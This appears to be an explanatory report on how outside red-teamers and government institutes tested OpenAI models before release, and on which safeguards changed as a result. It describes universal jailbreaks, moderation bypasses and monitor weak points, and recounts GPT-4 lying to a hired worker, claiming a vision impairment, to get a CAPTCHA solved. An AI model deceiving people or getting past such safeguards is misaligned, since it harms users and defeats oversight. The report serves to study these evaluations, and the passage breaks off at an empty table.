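# What external pre-deployment testing has changed in frontier AI model releases

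## Who tests frontier models before release, and what counts as a change?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time, as OpenAI's GPT-4 was in 2023. In external pre-deployment testing, people outside the company that built the model test it, or the protections around it, before release. OpenAI brought in outside specialists to test GPT-4, other leading developers did the same, and government institutes in Britain and the United States joined them in 2024. A company or government can learn from a tester's report how dangerous a model is, even if the model does not change. It is harder to establish whether the report changes what the company releases, because nearly everything between the finding and the launch happens inside the company, which also writes the main public account of it.

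### From training run to launch

A developer first trains a model on a very large body of text and other data, then trains it further to follow instructions, hold a conversation and refuse certain requests. Engineers save copies of the model, called snapshots, during training, and outside testers usually work on one snapshot while training continues. The version they test may therefore differ from the one customers get. A fault in the tested snapshot may be gone by launch for reasons unrelated to the testing, and a new fault may have appeared.

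A safeguard is any measure against misuse or harmful behaviour. Developers train some safeguards into the model, such as learned refusals, and build others around it. The most common safeguard built around the model is a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Companies also monitor accounts and ban some users. Testers may get the model with all, some or none of these safeguards, and their results mean little unless the reader knows which were in place.

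The company's own staff do most of the testing and compare the results with danger thresholds in the company's safety policy. Outside testers tend to join late, work through an account or a programming interface, and report privately to the company. Executives then decide whether to launch the model, wait, or release it to a smaller group first. At launch, the company publishes a system card (some developers call it a model card), which describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards. For many releases, the card is the only place where the public learns that outsiders tested the model.

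### Testing the model and testing its safeguards

Some tests measure what a model can do, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw or helping someone through a difficult step in a virology laboratory. A refusal doesn't show whether the model has the ability being tested, so developers often supply a helpful-only model, a version with its refusals removed. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 notice from the US standards institute NIST, says developers frequently give the government's testers models with reduced or removed safeguards for this purpose.

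To test safeguards, by contrast, testers work with the version of the model customers will get, with every protection switched on, and try to extract what it should withhold. This is a form of red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave to find its weaknesses. A way of prompting that gets past the safeguards is called a jailbreak. Testers call a jailbreak universal if it works across a whole class of forbidden requests, and they take it much more seriously than one that works only with a particular wording.

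Tests can show that a model is highly capable but weakly safeguarded. According to the business magazine Raconteur, British government tests found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, far outperformed other models at biological research, but several jailbreaks got past its guardrails. These results matter more together, because a jailbreak exposes little in a weak model, and sound safeguards keep most users from getting dangerous help from a strong one.

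Jailbreaks and high scores on capability tests call for different responses. A jailbreak is a defect that a company can try to repair. A high capability score is not a defect in the ordinary sense, since the same skill at finding software flaws can help both attackers and defenders. The developer could retrain the model without the hazardous material, but that is slow and expensive close to launch. More often, a worrying capability result leads to a decision about safeguards or who gets access, so a test can be useful without leading to a repair.

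Testers also examine how a model behaves when nobody is attacking it, including whether it deceives its user, cheats at a task or works around its instructions. Evaluation awareness complicates these tests. A model that recognises a test may behave well because it is being tested, which makes good behaviour hard to interpret.

### The testers

This report refers often to two government bodies. One is the AI Safety Institute, which the British government set up in November 2023 and renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. This report calls it UK AISI under both names. Its staff test models for dangerous capabilities, mainly in biology, chemistry and cyberattack, and also put much of their effort into breaking safeguards.

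CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, has had three names. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. It still had that name in May 2026, but by October it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence.

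CAISI focuses on national security risks, and evaluators from other parts of the government can take part in its work, some of which is classified. NIST counted more than 40 completed evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. CAISI is a small office. An Associated Press story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), put its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. The story also reported that the government hired and dismissed a director within days in April 2026, that a successor resigned after a few months, and that the centre has had no permanent head since. Two former officials told the news agency that the staff now report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could lead to altered or muted findings, while others quoted in the story think it might bring the centre more prominence and perhaps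 more money.

The private testers are more specialised:

- METR, a nonprofit research group in California, measures how long and how difficult a task a model can finish on its own. It also studies whether models cheat on such tasks.
- Apollo Research, founded in London, looks for deception and scheming, that is, a model pursuing aims that it hides from the people in charge of it.
- SecureBio, a nonprofit, tests knowledge and skills that could help someone make a biological weapon.
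- Irregular, a security company known until 2025 as Pattern Labs, tests hacking ability.

Developers also bring in individual experts, such as chemists, virologists, security researchers and specialists in fraud or elections. They usually work alone or in small groups under the company's direction, and few publish anything under their own names. This makes them the hardest group of testers to link to specific changes.

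### What powers the testers have

These testers work by agreement with the developer, and that agreement gives them no power to block a launch, even if the developer disregards a finding.

The US agreements date from August 2024, when CAISI, then under its original name, announced arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that the agency later renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. NIST lists "voluntary product improvements" among the things the agreements support, and developers are not obliged to make them. UK AISI's findings are not binding either, as Raconteur notes. The institute also can't be sure of getting models to test. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed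 reports in September 2026 that both companies might not submit their new models.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, made the American arrangements more formal. Section 3 directs several departments to build a classified benchmark of what AI models can do in cyberattack and cyberdefence, and to set the threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models qualify, in consultation with other officials. The departments must also design a voluntary framework through which developers can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" who will get it early.

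The order allows the government up to 30 days of access to a model before the date the developer plans to release it to other trusted partners. Press accounts usually describe this period as the 30 days before release, but the release to partners may come well before the public can use the model. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for developing or releasing a model.

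The framework itself is harder to describe because the White House has kept it private. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, and that an official said on 3 August 2026 that the framework had been ready by its deadline. Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that there was no plan to publish the text (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that it was still unpublished on 10 September.

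Most of what is known about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people who were briefed on White House meetings or familiar with the discussions. According to their account in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework applies only to closed models, which developers do not let others download. A covered model must have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but neither phrase is clearly defined. During the review, the model is kept in a high-security environment, employees' access to it is limited, and detailed logs record who uses it. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they will release. This would reduce the differences between the tested and released models, but it would also leave less time to act on what testers find.

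If these accounts are right, the framework's definition is wider than the order's, since "national security risks" could include biological weapons, while the order's benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. Outsiders have no way to confirm this. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists raises the related objection that the NSA director controls both the standard and its application, and nobody outside can catch an error. It proposes using federally funded research centres, which do not depend on the developers' money, as third-party assessors. The NSA has a key role in the testing programme, but DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reported in August that the agency's deputy director would not say which companies had joined.

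The heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president, and Elon Musk, for SpaceX, made a further voluntary commitment on 29 September 2026, when they signed an accord with President Trump. Each company is to set up internal controls, hire an independent external auditor to assess whether they work, and have a committee of its board read the results (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding". The six companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026, but the pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for finishing the audits (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Auditing a company's controls is also a different job from trying to break a particular model, as a tester does.

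Disclosure laws in some places require developers to publish safety information but don't give testers any power. A few companies have also brought in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with nearly the same access as employees, but they too depend on the company's consent. Testers can still have influence, because a company may fear embarrassment or want the flaw fixed, and a government can put pressure on a company in ways that go beyond a testing agreement. The US government did hold models back in 2026.

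### Six kinds of change

There is no veto to look for, so the evidence that testing mattered has to come from what developers did. Their responses fall into six kinds, some much easier to see from outside than others.

| Kind of change | What the developer does | What an outsider can see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retrained model | Trains the model further so that it behaves differently | Little, unless someone compares two snapshots |
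| New or stronger safeguard | Adds or tightens a classifier, a refusal or monitoring | A known attack stops working |
| Product fix | Repairs the ordinary software around the model, such as the permissions of an agent that can use a computer | A technical note or an update |
| Restricted access | Releases the model to fewer people, or leaves out a feature | Who can use the model |
| Later date | Postpones the launch | A delay, if the company had announced a date |
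| Revised document | Corrects or adds to a system card or risk report | The difference between versions, if both are public |

The kinds of change overlap. A company that trains a model to refuse a newly discovered attack has both retrained the model and strengthened a safeguard, and a company may delay a launch to make time for either. In the last row, a document counts as revised when an outsider's criticism led the company to correct a claim, add a missing risk or alter a conclusion. A system card that merely includes a tester's results does not count, because the company would have published a card anyway and including the results does not change the model.

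Companies find many faults themselves, and a safeguard that appears after an outside test may already have been planned. A workable standard is therefore to count only changes that the developer or the tester publicly attributes to an outside finding. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), for example, attributes concrete security improvements at both companies to evaluations that CAISI carried out with UK AISI. The three-paragraph notice doesn't describe the flaws or the repairs, but the companies' own posts do.

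Counting credited changes misses those kept secret under confidentiality agreements. That gap has probably widened in the United States, where CAISI has stopped publishing its research; according to ABC News, Congress began asking why in August 2026. The count may also include changes the company would have made anyway, because thanking an outside tester is easy and looks responsible. It is unknown how far the two errors offset each other. The absence of a credited change is therefore weak evidence that nothing changed. A credited change is better evidence that something changed than of the reason for it.

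### Four questions for every case

Credited changes differ a good deal in quality. Four questions help to sort them:

1. Did the finding come before release?
2. Is the change described specifically?
3. Does the tester confirm it?
4. Was the fix retested?

Timing comes first because if a company repairs a model a month after launch, the public has had the faulty version for that month. Timing also helps establish cause, since a finding that arrived after the company had settled on a change cannot have produced it. Specific statements about a change are worth more than vague ones because they can turn out to be false. A company that says it added a classifier for a named class of request has made a specific statement, whereas "strengthened its safeguards" fits almost any course of events.

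The tester's confirmation matters because the tester knows what the original problem was and the company has an interest in making it sound minor. But a tester may confirm only that it reported a flaw, or that the company told it of a repair, without having seen the repaired system. This is the reason for asking about a retest, which here means a second test, by the party that found the problem, of the version said to be fixed. A repeat test by the company's own staff is useful evidence but does not count as a retest.

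Even a good result leaves a lot open. In an invented example, an outside tester tries a jailbreak on ten different forbidden requests, and it succeeds on eight. The company adds a classifier, the tester runs the same attack on the same ten requests, and it succeeds on one.

The drop is probably real, and it is good evidence that the fix weakened this particular attack. If the classifier had no effect, a drop at least this large would occur by chance only about 3 times in 1,000. The tester also ran both trials, so the result doesn't depend on the company's own report.

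The size of the remaining risk is much less certain. If the ten requests fairly represent the whole class, one success is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45% (95% confidence interval). Even a 10% success rate may not be a small risk. If each attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding, an attacker who tries ten times has about a 65% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). If success instead depends on the particular request, the one that worked may work every time anyone makes it.

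The classifier may have learned only the pattern of this jailbreak, in which case a modest rewording could bring the success rate back up. A careful tester would spend the second session adapting the attack as well as repeating it. The figures also don't show how many legitimate requests the classifier blocks. A classifier that blocked half of all legitimate chemistry questions would score just as well on these ten requests, and the company might loosen it soon after launch when customers complained. And if the company trained the model further or adjusted the classifier before release, the 1 in 10 result came from a different version than the one customers used.

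## What did OpenAI change because of outside red-teamers, from GPT-4 to GPT-4o?

OpenAI has brought in outside red-teamers for its major releases since it launched the image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022. Most public information about the results comes from the system cards for GPT-4, GPT-4V, DALL·E 3 and GPT-4o, published between March 2023 and August 2024. The evidence that a red-teamer changed something is usually a sentence or two in which OpenAI connects a finding to a fix. Some of these sentences are specific, but others do little more than thank the red-teamers.

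### From a finding to a fix

OpenAI's staff first decide which risks to look at, based largely on early in-house results, and recruit people who know those subjects. They also choose which version of the model the recruits will see. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) explain in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* that testing a version without safeguards can expose a problem early enough to influence training, but the result may be out of date once the safeguards are on. A version with all its safeguards is much closer to the product but exists only late in development.

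The red-teamers record their prompts and the model's answers, often with a category and a rating of how serious the problem is. OpenAI's staff then check whether an existing policy covers the example and whether the answer breaks it. If no policy applies, they decide whether to write one or to change how the model should behave. OpenAI makes the final decision, though Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that testers and the company may disagree about what is acceptable.

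OpenAI often turns red-teamers' findings into tests. Staff have a language model write many more prompts like the red-teamers' and run the enlarged set on later versions. For instance, red-teamers discovered that GPT-4 could encode and decode text, and OpenAI responded by studying whether one model could encode a message for another to read. Ahmad and colleagues mention no resulting safeguard. Such a test may well improve later models, but a GPT-4 user would not have noticed a difference.

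### GPT-4: prompts for refusal training

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI began recruiting outside experts the same month. More than 50 took part before the launch on 14 March 2023, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*. Their fields included chemistry, nuclear risk, cybersecurity, disinformation, law and healthcare. They tested early versions with few safeguards, then versions with safeguards still in development. OpenAI does not report that they tested the exact version it launched. Its own staff tested that version on 10 March.

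The clearest change that OpenAI credits to outside red-teamers is in how GPT-4 handles requests about dangerous chemistry. An early version answered an expert's question about making a dangerous chemical at home with a set of steps, and the launch version refused. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI writes that the experts' recommendations and training data "fed into our mitigations and improvements for the model", and gives the example of collecting more data to improve refusals of such requests. But the published evidence is a single prompt, and OpenAI warns in the system card that it picked its examples to illustrate particular problems. It gives no refusal rates for dangerous chemistry before and after the change.

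According to the system card, OpenAI used red-teamers' prompts to train the model when to refuse a request. Most of the training prompts came from ordinary users who had consented, but OpenAI added prompts from red-teamers, machine-written prompts and prompts from existing collections "to enrich the training dataset". A copy of GPT-4 compared the model's answer with a written rubric and sorted it into a category, such as a proper refusal, an evasive one, forbidden content or an acceptable answer. Training then rewarded the model for refusing requests that staff knew to be harmful and for answering ones they knew to be safe.

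The red-teamers contributed an unknown share of the material for one part of GPT-4's training. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to answer requests for forbidden content. That figure can't be used to measure the red-teamers' contribution, because it compares two different models and reflects everything OpenAI did to make the newer one safer.

OpenAI reported no changes in response to some other findings. One red-teamer connected GPT-4 to a set of chemistry tools and used it to find purchasable alternatives to a leukaemia drug. OpenAI notes that the same procedure could find substitutes for dangerous compounds. It concludes that developers should test models together with the tools people will attach to them, but names no safeguard against this use. OpenAI also asked expert forecasters how the way it launched GPT-4 might affect the race between AI developers. They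 predicted that waiting another six months would slow the race, but the system card does not mention a delay in response.

The one person OpenAI names in connection with a specific fault, software engineer Shane Jones, was not one of the red-teamers. He publicly reported that GPT-4 sometimes accepted encoded requests for images after refusing the same requests in plain English. The fault involved DALL·E 3, which came out in autumn 2023, so OpenAI must have added the passage months after GPT-4's launch. The company thanks Jones and writes that it is researching more consistent refusals, but it does not claim to have fixed the problem.

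### The autonomy test of GPT-4

In the best-known outside test of GPT-4, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR, examined whether the model could gather resources and copy itself without human help. ARC put GPT-4 inside a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC investigated whether this program, given a cloud server, a little money and paid access to a language model, could earn more money, set up more copies and make itself harder to stop. The tasks included phishing a particular person, installing an open-source model on a new server and hiring people online for small jobs. In one exchange, the model got a hired worker to solve a CAPTCHA by claiming to have a vision impairment.

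ARC concluded that the versions it tested were ineffective at replicating on their own. But OpenAI discloses that ARC never had the final version and could not train the model further for the task. OpenAI also says that the final version could work with more text at once and was in some cases better at solving problems, and that limits in such areas had held the earlier versions back. The GPT-4 System Card states that ARC would need to test the final version, and do its own additional training, before anyone could reach "a reliable judgement". OpenAI launched GPT-4 without that further work.

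OpenAI connects no change in GPT-4 to the test. The result was reassuring, so it gave the company nothing to fix, though it may have made the decision to launch easier. METR's *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (2023), published three days after the release, gives the group's own account. The test's longer-lasting influence was probably on what developers measure. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, called this group of abilities "autonomous replication and adaptation". By August 2024, OpenAI was reporting results from in-house tests of GPT-4o under the same name, along with results on some of METR's tasks.

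### GPT-4V: red-team examples as training data

GPT-4V is a version of GPT-4 that can take images as input. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) lists 25 red-teamers in its acknowledgements but gives neither a total nor dates for their work. Early access to the system began in March 2023, and at least some of the findings concern early versions.

This card links red-teaming to training more directly than the other three. Red-teamers tested whether the model would draw conclusions about people that the picture did not support, and early versions frequently produced stereotypes. OpenAI says it trained the model to refuse such requests using "data collected through our red teaming campaigns". Reviewers checked the examples before OpenAI added them to the training set. In the company's own tests afterwards, the model refused every request of this kind.

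This credit is very specific, identifying the material, what OpenAI did with it and the resulting behaviour. But the size of the effect is unknown, because OpenAI gives no refusal rate from before the training. It gives a before-and-after figure only for style. The proportion of refusals that were suitably short rose from 7.5% to 50%. OpenAI also calls the blanket refusal conservative and hopes later versions can answer questions about people in low-risk cases.

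The model's refusals to identify people seem to have a different origin, since OpenAI does not credit red-teamers for them. OpenAI had studied how early users were using the system to identify people. It also built its own tests from public photo collections and pictures of employees, and reports that the model refused more than 98% of requests to name someone. Some outside users wanted the model to say more about people. Blind and partially sighted people who tried it through the app Be My Eyes wanted to know what the people around them looked like, and OpenAI responded that it was designing safeguards that would let the app describe faces without naming anyone.

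The limits on medical use do follow from red-teaming, but they are only advice. Medically trained testers found that GPT-4V sometimes interpreted a scan correctly and sometimes got the same question wrong. It could also confuse the patient's left and right, which is dangerous in a diagnosis. OpenAI concluded that the model was not "fit for performing any medical function". The GPT-4V system card doesn't include medical questions in its list of requests about people that the model refuses, so a user who never read the card would not have encountered this limit.

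Red-teamers testing for hateful content found that the model usually refused when a user named a well-known hate group but could miss obscure groups and symbols. OpenAI added refusals for some of the obviously harmful cases and acknowledged that others remained. Red-teamers also found that the order of the images could change the model's answer, and OpenAI left that problem for future versions.

### DALL·E 3: two accounts of the same work

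DALL·E 3 is an image generator, not a general-purpose model, but OpenAI built it into ChatGPT and tested it in much the same way. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) names 16 red-teamers but, again, gives no total. According to the card, they worked "at various points in the development process". They used the system through both ChatGPT and the programming interface, and the two did not always have the same safeguards.

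The red-teamers found that they could get pictures of public figures by hinting at who they meant, and that changing the visual style could get round refusals or make a fictitious event look more convincing. OpenAI strengthened its protections for public figures by adding refusals, extending its list of blocked names and using a classifier to check finished images. In a trial with 500 machine-written prompts, the share of images showing public figures fell from 2.5% with an early version to zero with the launch version. On 500 harder prompts drawn from real use, 0.7% of images still showed public figures.

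But OpenAI attributes these protections mainly to an early trial with users, in which it analysed more than 100,000 requests. It says the red-teaming was consistent with the trial's findings. The card does not make clear whether the outside testers spotted the problem first or confirmed something the company already knew. For realistic pictures of fictitious events, the card describes monitoring that was still in development.

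A year later, Ahmad and colleagues gave the red-teamers more credit. They wrote that open-ended red-teaming of DALL·E 3 uncovered gaps involving misleading images, sexual content and self-harm. OpenAI then used the red-teamers' prompts as seeds for automated tests, in which a classifier checked whether the language model in front of DALL·E 3 had refused a forbidden request or adequately rewritten it. But in the card, OpenAI names the user trial and text generated by GPT-4 as the two main sources of its test prompts. Both accounts can be true, since GPT-4 may have generated its text from the red-teamers' seeds, but someone who read only the card would not have learned of their contribution. Publicly credited changes may therefore undercount the influence of outside testers, even when nobody is trying to hide it.

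The same paper gives an example of a fix before release. Red-teamers found that harmless-looking words could stand in for forbidden ones and get past the filters on sexual images, and OpenAI "then reinforced the mitigations before deploying the system". The source is the 2022 DALL·E 2 card. OpenAI's DALL·E 3 card reports that early versions of that model were prone to the same weakness. Those versions may not yet have had all their filters, so this doesn't prove that the first repair failed, but it suggests that developers have to check each new model for old faults.

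### GPT-4o: a voice that copied the user

GPT-4o can process and produce speech directly, without a separate program to turn speech into text and back. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports the largest red-teaming effort of the four, with more than 100 people from 29 countries who together spoke 45 languages. The GPT-4 testers had come mostly from English-speaking Western countries, a bias OpenAI acknowledged at the time. The GPT-4o testers worked in four phases from early March to late June 2024.

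| Phase | Red-teamers | What they tested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | Early snapshots, in single exchanges of speech or text |
| 2 | 30 | Snapshots with early safeguards, now also taking images |
| 3 | 65 | Snapshots and release candidates with improved safeguards |
| 4 | 65 | Final candidates, through the voice mode of the iPhone app |

This design comes closer to a retest than anything in the earlier system cards, because outsiders saw the safeguards develop and then tested release candidates. Judging by the numbers, some people took part in more than one phase. But OpenAI does not report whether the testers who found a particular fault retested it after a fix.

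The best-known fault was that the model, in rare cases, imitated the user's voice without being asked. In the card, OpenAI writes only that this came up "during testing". About three months later, Ahmad and colleagues attributed the discovery to red-teaming and wrote that its data "informed the development of robust mitigations and evaluations".

In response, OpenAI trained the model with a small set of preset voices, recorded with actors, as the examples of correct speech. It also built a classifier that checks the output as the model produces it and blocks the answer if the voice departs from the chosen preset. The red-teamers plausibly influenced the classifier, since it is meant to catch the fault they found. It is less clear that they prompted the use of preset voices, because OpenAI had already identified the danger of impersonation with Voice Engine, its earlier speech generator, and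 might well have restricted the voices anyway.

In OpenAI's own tests, the classifier caught every meaningful departure from the preset voice. Its precision, the share of flagged cases that were real, was 96% in English and 95% in other languages. Precision depends heavily on how common the fault is among the test examples. If half of them contained a wrong voice, the classifier must have flagged about 4% of the correct ones. At that rate, if a wrong voice occurred in 1 live conversation in 1,000, the classifier would cut off roughly 40 correct conversations for each faulty one. OpenAI doesn't publish the mix, so the true number could be far lower. It acknowledges that the classifier ended more non-English conversations than necessary.

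The card has proper before-and-after figures for two other risks: identifying a person by voice and making guesses about a speaker. OpenAI trained the model further in both cases.

| Behaviour in OpenAI's tests | Early version | Deployed version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refuses to identify a speaker when it should | 83% | 98% |
| Answers a request about a speaker when it should, as with a famous quotation | 70% | 83% |
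| Handles questions about a speaker's traits correctly | 60% | 84% |

GPT-4o improved on both rows, whereas a model that simply refused more often would have improved on the first and got worse on the second. This is better evidence of a real gain than a higher refusal rate alone. It is less clear how much of the gain the red-teamers caused. They examined the identification of people and guesses about personal traits, and OpenAI credits them with having "motivated the creation of several quantitative evaluations", but it does not specify which ones or connect the extra training to a particular finding.

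OpenAI said its remedies for some problems found in its own and outside testing were at an early stage or still in development. Background noise, echoes and interruptions could weaken the safeguards, and the model sometimes spoke a foreign language with the wrong accent. Red-teamers could also get it to repeat conspiracy theories aloud, and some worried that an emotional delivery would make these more persuasive.

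### Which findings came in time?

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 with text output only. Voice came later, after a postponement, and was still in what OpenAI called a limited alpha on 8 August, the date of the system card. Red-teaming took place both before and after the May launch.

Findings from March and April could have influenced the text version released in May, but OpenAI does not credit any text safeguard to them. It writes that its evaluation of text and images found no risks beyond those in the GPT-4 and GPT-4V system cards. Findings from June came too late for the May release but could still have influenced the voice mode, because the red-teamers were still testing its release candidates.

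METR tested GPT-4o for autonomy and Apollo Research tested it for scheming, both after the text launch in May, so their results could not have changed what OpenAI released then. METR ran the model on 86 tasks in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general research, and found no significant increase in these abilities over GPT-4. Apollo thought it unlikely that the model was capable of catastrophic scheming.

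OpenAI's own tests of GPT-4o were also disputed. The model was the first big application of the company's Preparedness Framework, a recently adopted set of in-house rules for measuring catastrophic risks. In July 2024 the Washington Post, citing three people familiar with the matter, reported that staff had compressed these tests into a single week to meet a May launch date set by the company's leaders. One of the three said "We basically failed at the process" and that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

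OpenAI disputed part of this. Its spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. Held added that OpenAI had initially held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work, and promised more time in future. A member of the preparedness team told the newspaper that a week was enough to complete the tests, but conceded that the timing had been "squeezed". In April the team had agreed with senior executives that if the results were alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that it had already tested.

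The two sides agree that the preparedness tests took a week but disagree about whether that was enough. The report does not cover the outside red-teaming, which had been going on since March, so it is not evidence that the red-teamers were rushed. A week is too short for much retraining and retesting, so the realistic responses to a serious problem found that late were to use the older version or delay the release. The fallback made using the older version practical. Outsiders could not compare any of this with OpenAI's own account until the card appeared in August, more than two months after the text launch.

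### Credit in later cards

OpenAI kept using outside red-teamers, but the examples it has published since are more often about measurement. For o1, a reasoning model from later in 2024, Ahmad and colleagues describe scientists who helped assess how well the model could write biological experiment protocols and handle laboratory safety, but report no change resulting from that work. OpenAI did describe individual flaws and fixes in 2025, in a separate post about its work with the American and British government institutes, not in a system card.

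OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), published with a new image generator in March of that year, reports that the company turned thousands of the red-teamers' adversarial conversations into an automated test of its safeguards. OpenAI scored how often the system avoided forbidden content and how often it avoided refusing legitimate requests. This is stronger evidence than the single chemistry prompt in the GPT-4 report because it covers many attacks and also measures wrongful refusals. But readers can't tell from a combined score which finding led to which safeguard, and OpenAI ran the test itself, without sending the red-teamers back to try again.

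## Which safeguards did the UK and US institutes get strengthened?

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, both published on 12 September 2025, give the fullest public record of government testers finding faults in AI safeguards and developers fixing them.

Most of the record concerns biological weapons. Both companies had recently decided to protect their newest models as if the models could help someone with limited training make such a weapon, although neither company had established that they could. The institutes were therefore attacking new or prototype safeguards, in which testers could expect to find many flaws.

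### OpenAI's biological safeguards

ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI released on 17 July 2025, is a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web, run code and work in accounts the user connects. It has several layers of protection against biological misuse. OpenAI trained the model to refuse help with weapons and to give only general answers on other risky biology topics. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology and passes them to a slower monitor, a second AI model that reasons about whether an answer is dangerous and can block it. OpenAI also bans users who try to get dangerous answers. To be useful to an attacker, a jailbreak has to get past both the model's own refusals and the monitoring.

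UK AISI began attacking these safeguards in May. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the early tests used o3, an older OpenAI model, with an earlier set of protections. Over four rounds of testing, with OpenAI patching weaknesses between rounds, UK AISI found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI wrote on launch day that it had patched all seven and would give UK AISI the updated system for further testing.

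That further testing included GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August. GPT-5 used the same classifier and monitor as ChatGPT Agent, so UK AISI was in effect attacking the repaired system again. The institute found several ways past the model's own refusals. The monitor flagged most of the resulting answers, but one jailbreak got past every layer. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on launch day, says this jailbreak "is being patched", so the model was released before the fix was finished. The September post gives no date for the repair.

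By September, OpenAI counted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports from UK AISI, and it describes three kinds of fix:

- **Product changes.** UK AISI found configurations that let harmful material go in or come out without triggering moderation, and OpenAI changed them.
- **Enforcement changes.** OpenAI corrected faults in the way its systems applied its policies.
- **Further training.** OpenAI retrained parts of its classifiers. It also used a set of UK AISI's universal jailbreaks to improve the monitoring and measure how well it worked.

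The configuration faults are a good argument for testing the whole product, because a classifier can't block material that never reaches it.

OpenAI does not publish how many fixes of each kind it made, or the monitor's scores before and after them. The July card gives one set of scores, from a deliberately difficult test that included jailbreaks an earlier monitor had missed. The monitor caught 84% of the dangerous content, and about 35% of what it flagged was acceptable. OpenAI repeated these figures in the GPT-5 card without running the test again, so they can't show whether UK AISI's later findings improved the monitor.

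The evidence for an overall improvement is UK AISI's judgment, as reported by OpenAI, that the full system had become substantially stronger. Towards the end, its testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal attack, and they set off many flags while developing one. OpenAI argues that a real attacker would probably have lost their account before finishing.

UK AISI could not test that argument directly, because OpenAI had switched off bans for the institute's testers. But before the ChatGPT Agent launch, OpenAI had tried its enforcement process on two days of traffic from other red-teamers. The process queued every active red-teamer for human review, and staff banned their accounts. This supports OpenAI's argument about someone who develops a jailbreak on its platform. It is less reassuring about someone who gets a finished jailbreak from its inventor, because many of the flags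 come from the trial and error of developing it.

### Other outside testers of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5

OpenAI also had private testers attack the biological safeguards. For ChatGPT Agent, it recruited 16 experienced red-teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety and gave them a pre-release version. They made 179 submissions. They thought the model had given unsafe help in 110 of them, and flagged the other 69 as safe but worth reviewing, including 25 in which the model had refused too much. Sixteen submissions exceeded OpenAI's internal threshold for biological risk. Before launch, OpenAI either patched each of these or decided that its policy allowed the content. It doesn't say how many it patched, so the number could be anything up to 16.

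FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, spent 40 hours over two weeks testing ChatGPT Agent and found three partial vulnerabilities, which let attacks past some layers of safeguards but not all. OpenAI reports no specific fix for them. In describing this work, it acknowledges that the safeguards rely heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, which could become a single point of failure. FAR.AI still found ChatGPT Agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a comparable way.

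SecureBio tested a helpful-only version, which correctly answered four of ten very hard biology questions that depended on searching the literature, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. Partway through testing, the product appeared to change. It began answering after one short step of reasoning instead of searching and working through problems at length, and it then scored below o3 on some tests. SecureBio's results therefore depended partly on when it ran each test.

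OpenAI decided to treat ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology, which triggered the full set of safeguards. It attributes that decision to gradual improvement over earlier models and does not specifically credit SecureBio's results. Outside experts did widen the range of dangers the safeguards covered. OpenAI's own threshold concerned a novice making a known biological threat, and experts who helped it think through possible attacks added the case of a model helping someone already trained. OpenAI reports that it addressed this case before launch. It credits the experts with this change, which came from consultation rather than a test of the model.

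For GPT-5, three further groups attacked the biological safeguards.

| Testers | Effort | What they found | OpenAI's response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
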